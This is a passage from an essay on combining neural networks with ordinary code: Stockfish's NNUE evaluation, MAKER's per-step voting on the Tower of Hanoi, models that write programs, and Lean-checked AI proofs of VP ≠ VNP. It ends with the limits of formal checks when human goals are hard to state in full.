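The search still has to stop long before most games end, so the engine has to score the positions where it stops. Until 2020, hand-written code calculated these scores from concepts that chess experts had chosen, such as king safety. In August 2020, the developers added a neural evaluation called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). Its inputs are simple facts, such as which piece is on which square. It learned from the scores that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions.

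The network is fast because a typical move changes few of its inputs. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts the weights for its old square from the first layer's totals and adds the weights for its new one, instead of recalculating the totals.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two tests of the neural evaluation against the hand-written one. The neural version was 92.8 Elo points stronger over 60,000 fast games and 89.5 points stronger over 40,000 slower ones. On the Elo scale, a player who is d points stronger has an expected score of

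1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 92.8 points therefore means scoring about 63%.

Both versions used alpha-beta search, so this is a fairly direct comparison of a network and code on the same task. The version with the network won even though it was slower. According to *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, it examined about 50 million positions a second, half as many as the version without the network.

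For a time, Stockfish used its network to score positions in which the two sides had roughly equal material, and hand-written code to score the rest. *Stockfish NNUE*, an article from a chess programming wiki, puts the gain from this mixture at about 20 Elo points. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first official release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor.

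By 2023, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted on Lichess, and the developers deleted it. *Remove classical evaluation* explains that it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code but was used only for positions that one side had nearly won, where its speed made up for its mistakes. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened Stockfish by between 1.7 and 2.4 points. The developers had hoped to find ideas for new network inputs in the old code, but they never did. In Stockfish 16.1, a second, quicker network took over the easily decided positions.

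This history weakens one argument for constructability. Segerie and Gédéon cite Stockfish as a program that became much stronger without growing much longer, but since 2020 a good part of its improvement has come from a network.

The deletion also had a drawback that Elo points don't measure. In the TalkChess forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a chess programmer objected that the old evaluation's elements matched concepts in strategy books, so an engine could use them to adapt to a person's level. People can still see which moves the search considered and how it scored them, but they can't see why the network preferred one position to another.

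The surrounding code limits the harm from the network's bad evaluations. If the network overrates a position where White is about to lose a queen, searching a few moves deeper will usually reveal the loss. Because ordinary code generates the legal moves, Stockfish can't play an illegal one, whatever the network outputs.

### Splitting a procedure into single steps

Stockfish uses a network because nobody can fully write down what makes a chess position good. MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, uses a network for a much easier task. Code prompts the network for one move at a time, collects votes on the answer, and includes the new position in the next prompt.

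Voting is affordable when the model is asked for one move at a time. A model that gets 99% of moves right will produce an entirely correct list of 1,000 moves only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a system that voted on whole lists would need a very large number of attempts before correct lists agreed. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, voting on whole lists would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on each move separately.

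When each vote decides a single move, longer tasks need few extra votes. For a 95% chance of finishing a million steps without an error, the same model would need the winning answer to lead by four votes at each step. For a billion steps, a lead of six would be enough.

MAKER discards suspicious answers, which helps keep mistakes independent, as this arithmetic requires. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. When Meyerson and colleagues repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

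*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classifies MAKER's method as random redundancy, because the code counts votes for each answer without testing whether it is right. If the model's most common answer to a step were wrong, more votes would only make that answer more likely to win.

People can read every request, vote and position in MAKER. Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing a task into small steps could also make AI safer, because a model that sees only one step is easier to audit and has less opportunity to cause harm. But in this experiment people supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. Models showed promise in early tests where they divided up the multiplication of large numbers themselves. It is not yet known whether every important task can be divided this way.

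### A network that writes the program

MAKER made at least three requests for each of its 1,048,575 moves, or more than 3 million in total. A model that can run code needs to write the five-line Tower of Hanoi program only once, and a computer can then print every move within seconds. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they were studying how reliably models can carry out long procedures themselves, so they left out models with tools when they measured error rates.

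Writing a program is more reliable than listing the moves because the network has to get fewer tokens right. If a model writes each token correctly with probability 0.9999 and each move takes 10 tokens, it has a 77% chance of listing every move correctly for eight disks, but less than 2% for 12 disks and practically none for 20. If the program takes 80 tokens, the model has a 99% chance of writing it correctly, and the same program works for any number of disks.

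After ordinary training, the small transformers described earlier almost never got the product of two four-digit numbers entirely right. But a model with a code tool only has to copy the numbers into an expression such as `8331 * 5015`.

Results for recent models point in the same direction but are harder to interpret, because systems such as Schema, which had models write down the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, give a model more than the ability to run code. To measure what that ability contributes, an experiment would have to vary it alone and keep the model, the questions and the amount of reasoning allowed the same.

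Running code removes mistakes in carrying out a procedure, but it doesn't remove mistakes in choosing one. Suppose someone asks how many days a festival lasts if it opens on 3 March and closes on 17 April, and a model writes:

```
days = date(2026, 4, 17) - date(2026, 3, 3)
```

The computer correctly calculates a difference of 45 days, but the festival is open on both the first day and the last, so it lasts 46. A reader who understands the question can spot the missing day much more easily in the program than in a network's activations. If nobody reads the program, the exact calculation makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy than it is.

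Many questions also mix exact and inexact work. Suppose a program has to find how many of 200 restaurant reviews are favourable. It can count perfectly, but if it searched for the word "good", it would include a review containing "not as good as last time". A better program would use a network to classify each review and then add up the results, much as Conjecture proposed.

### A network that proposes and code that checks

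A network can also propose answers for code to check, as when AI agents wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

In November 2026, AI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. Both multiply together one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and do this for every possible choice. The permanent adds up all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) shows that the grid with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

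A grid with 20 rows has more than 2 quintillion such products. The determinant has shortcuts that avoid calculating them all, and VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum number of operations for a grid with n rows. For large n and some positive constant c, it is

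2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)).

This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. For example, n⁵ is 2^(5 log n) with logarithms to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and produced a Lean version of about 73,000 lines. Less than four hours later, OpenAI published its own AI proof, which used a different approach and came with 440,000 lines of Lean.

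Nobody can fully explain how either network came up with its argument. Such searches can also be far too large to follow. According to The Next Web, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

Lean checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to follow the search that produced it. It accepts a step only if a small, fixed set of rules allows it. The rules are the same for every subject, so the check is non-content-specific in Shea's sense. If a network proposes 1,000 faulty proofs before a correct one, the faulty ones waste time but don't affect the result. MAKER's voting can't guarantee that mistakes are rejected, because a mistake that wins enough votes is accepted.

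### What the checker doesn't cover

A theorem in Lean has two parts, as in this very simple one:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that the order of two whole numbers doesn't affect their sum. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem from Lean's library. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, but it can't check that the statement is what anyone meant. In *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 makes this point about VP ≠ VNP. A person has to compare the formal theorem with the paper, in case the theorem leaves out a condition or changes a definition.

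Definitions can easily mislead. For example, Lean will accept a proof that 1 − 2 = 0 if the numbers are of the type `Nat`, which has no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero. The proof is correct, but a reader who assumed ordinary subtraction would misunderstand what it proved.

A proof can also rest on assumptions that its author has added. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean projects, includes *p-neq-np-lean*, which claims a machine-verified proof that the answer is no but relies on two added axioms. *P vs NP* (2026), another project there, states that its result depends on an unproved premise. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from such assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Fortnow still considers a solution to P versus NP far out of reach.

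VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle that problem either, because ordinary computers can not only add and multiply numbers but also work directly on the 0s and 1s that represent them. Nobody has proved that this wouldn't make the permanent easy to calculate.

Formally checking a proof doesn't settle every question about it. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that OpenAI published machine-checked solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, and that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in them. The checks in Lean guaranteed the logic but did not cover whether the solutions gave proper credit.

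Even a clear goal can be hard to put into a form that Lean can check. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he left it out of his written proof of a theorem. The step is that a computer can quickly combine the results of some fast calculations, using only simple operations on bits. Proving this formally was very complicated. AI is making such work easier, and OpenAI released a difficult formal proof in the same area before Fortnow's post appeared. But getting better at formal proof doesn't help to decide what the statement should be.

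The main difficulty with vague human goals is that it is hard to write down everything they require. Suppose a hospital wants a fair rota for its nurses. A program can check that every shift has three nurses, that nobody works two shifts at once, and that everyone works the same number of nights. A rota could meet all three conditions and still give the same nurse every Christmas night. The hospital can add a rule about Christmas, but there will be other holidays, school runs and sick relatives that nobody thought to mention.

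A powerful search can make these gaps matter more. Suppose one proposed rota in 10,000 is fair and passes the check, while one in 1,000 passes but is unfair in a way the rules don't cover. About 91% of the rotas that pass will then be unfair. Generating more proposals won't change that percentage, and a network trained on the checker's results may get better at producing either kind. Mathematics doesn't have this problem when the theorem is stated correctly, because proving the theorem is the whole goal.

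The check is still worth having, because it guarantees that no shift is short of staff. Someone then has to judge whether the rota is fair. The nurses could do that for a handful of rotas. If the hospital used another network to compare thousands, it would again depend on a judgement about fairness that nobody could fully inspect.
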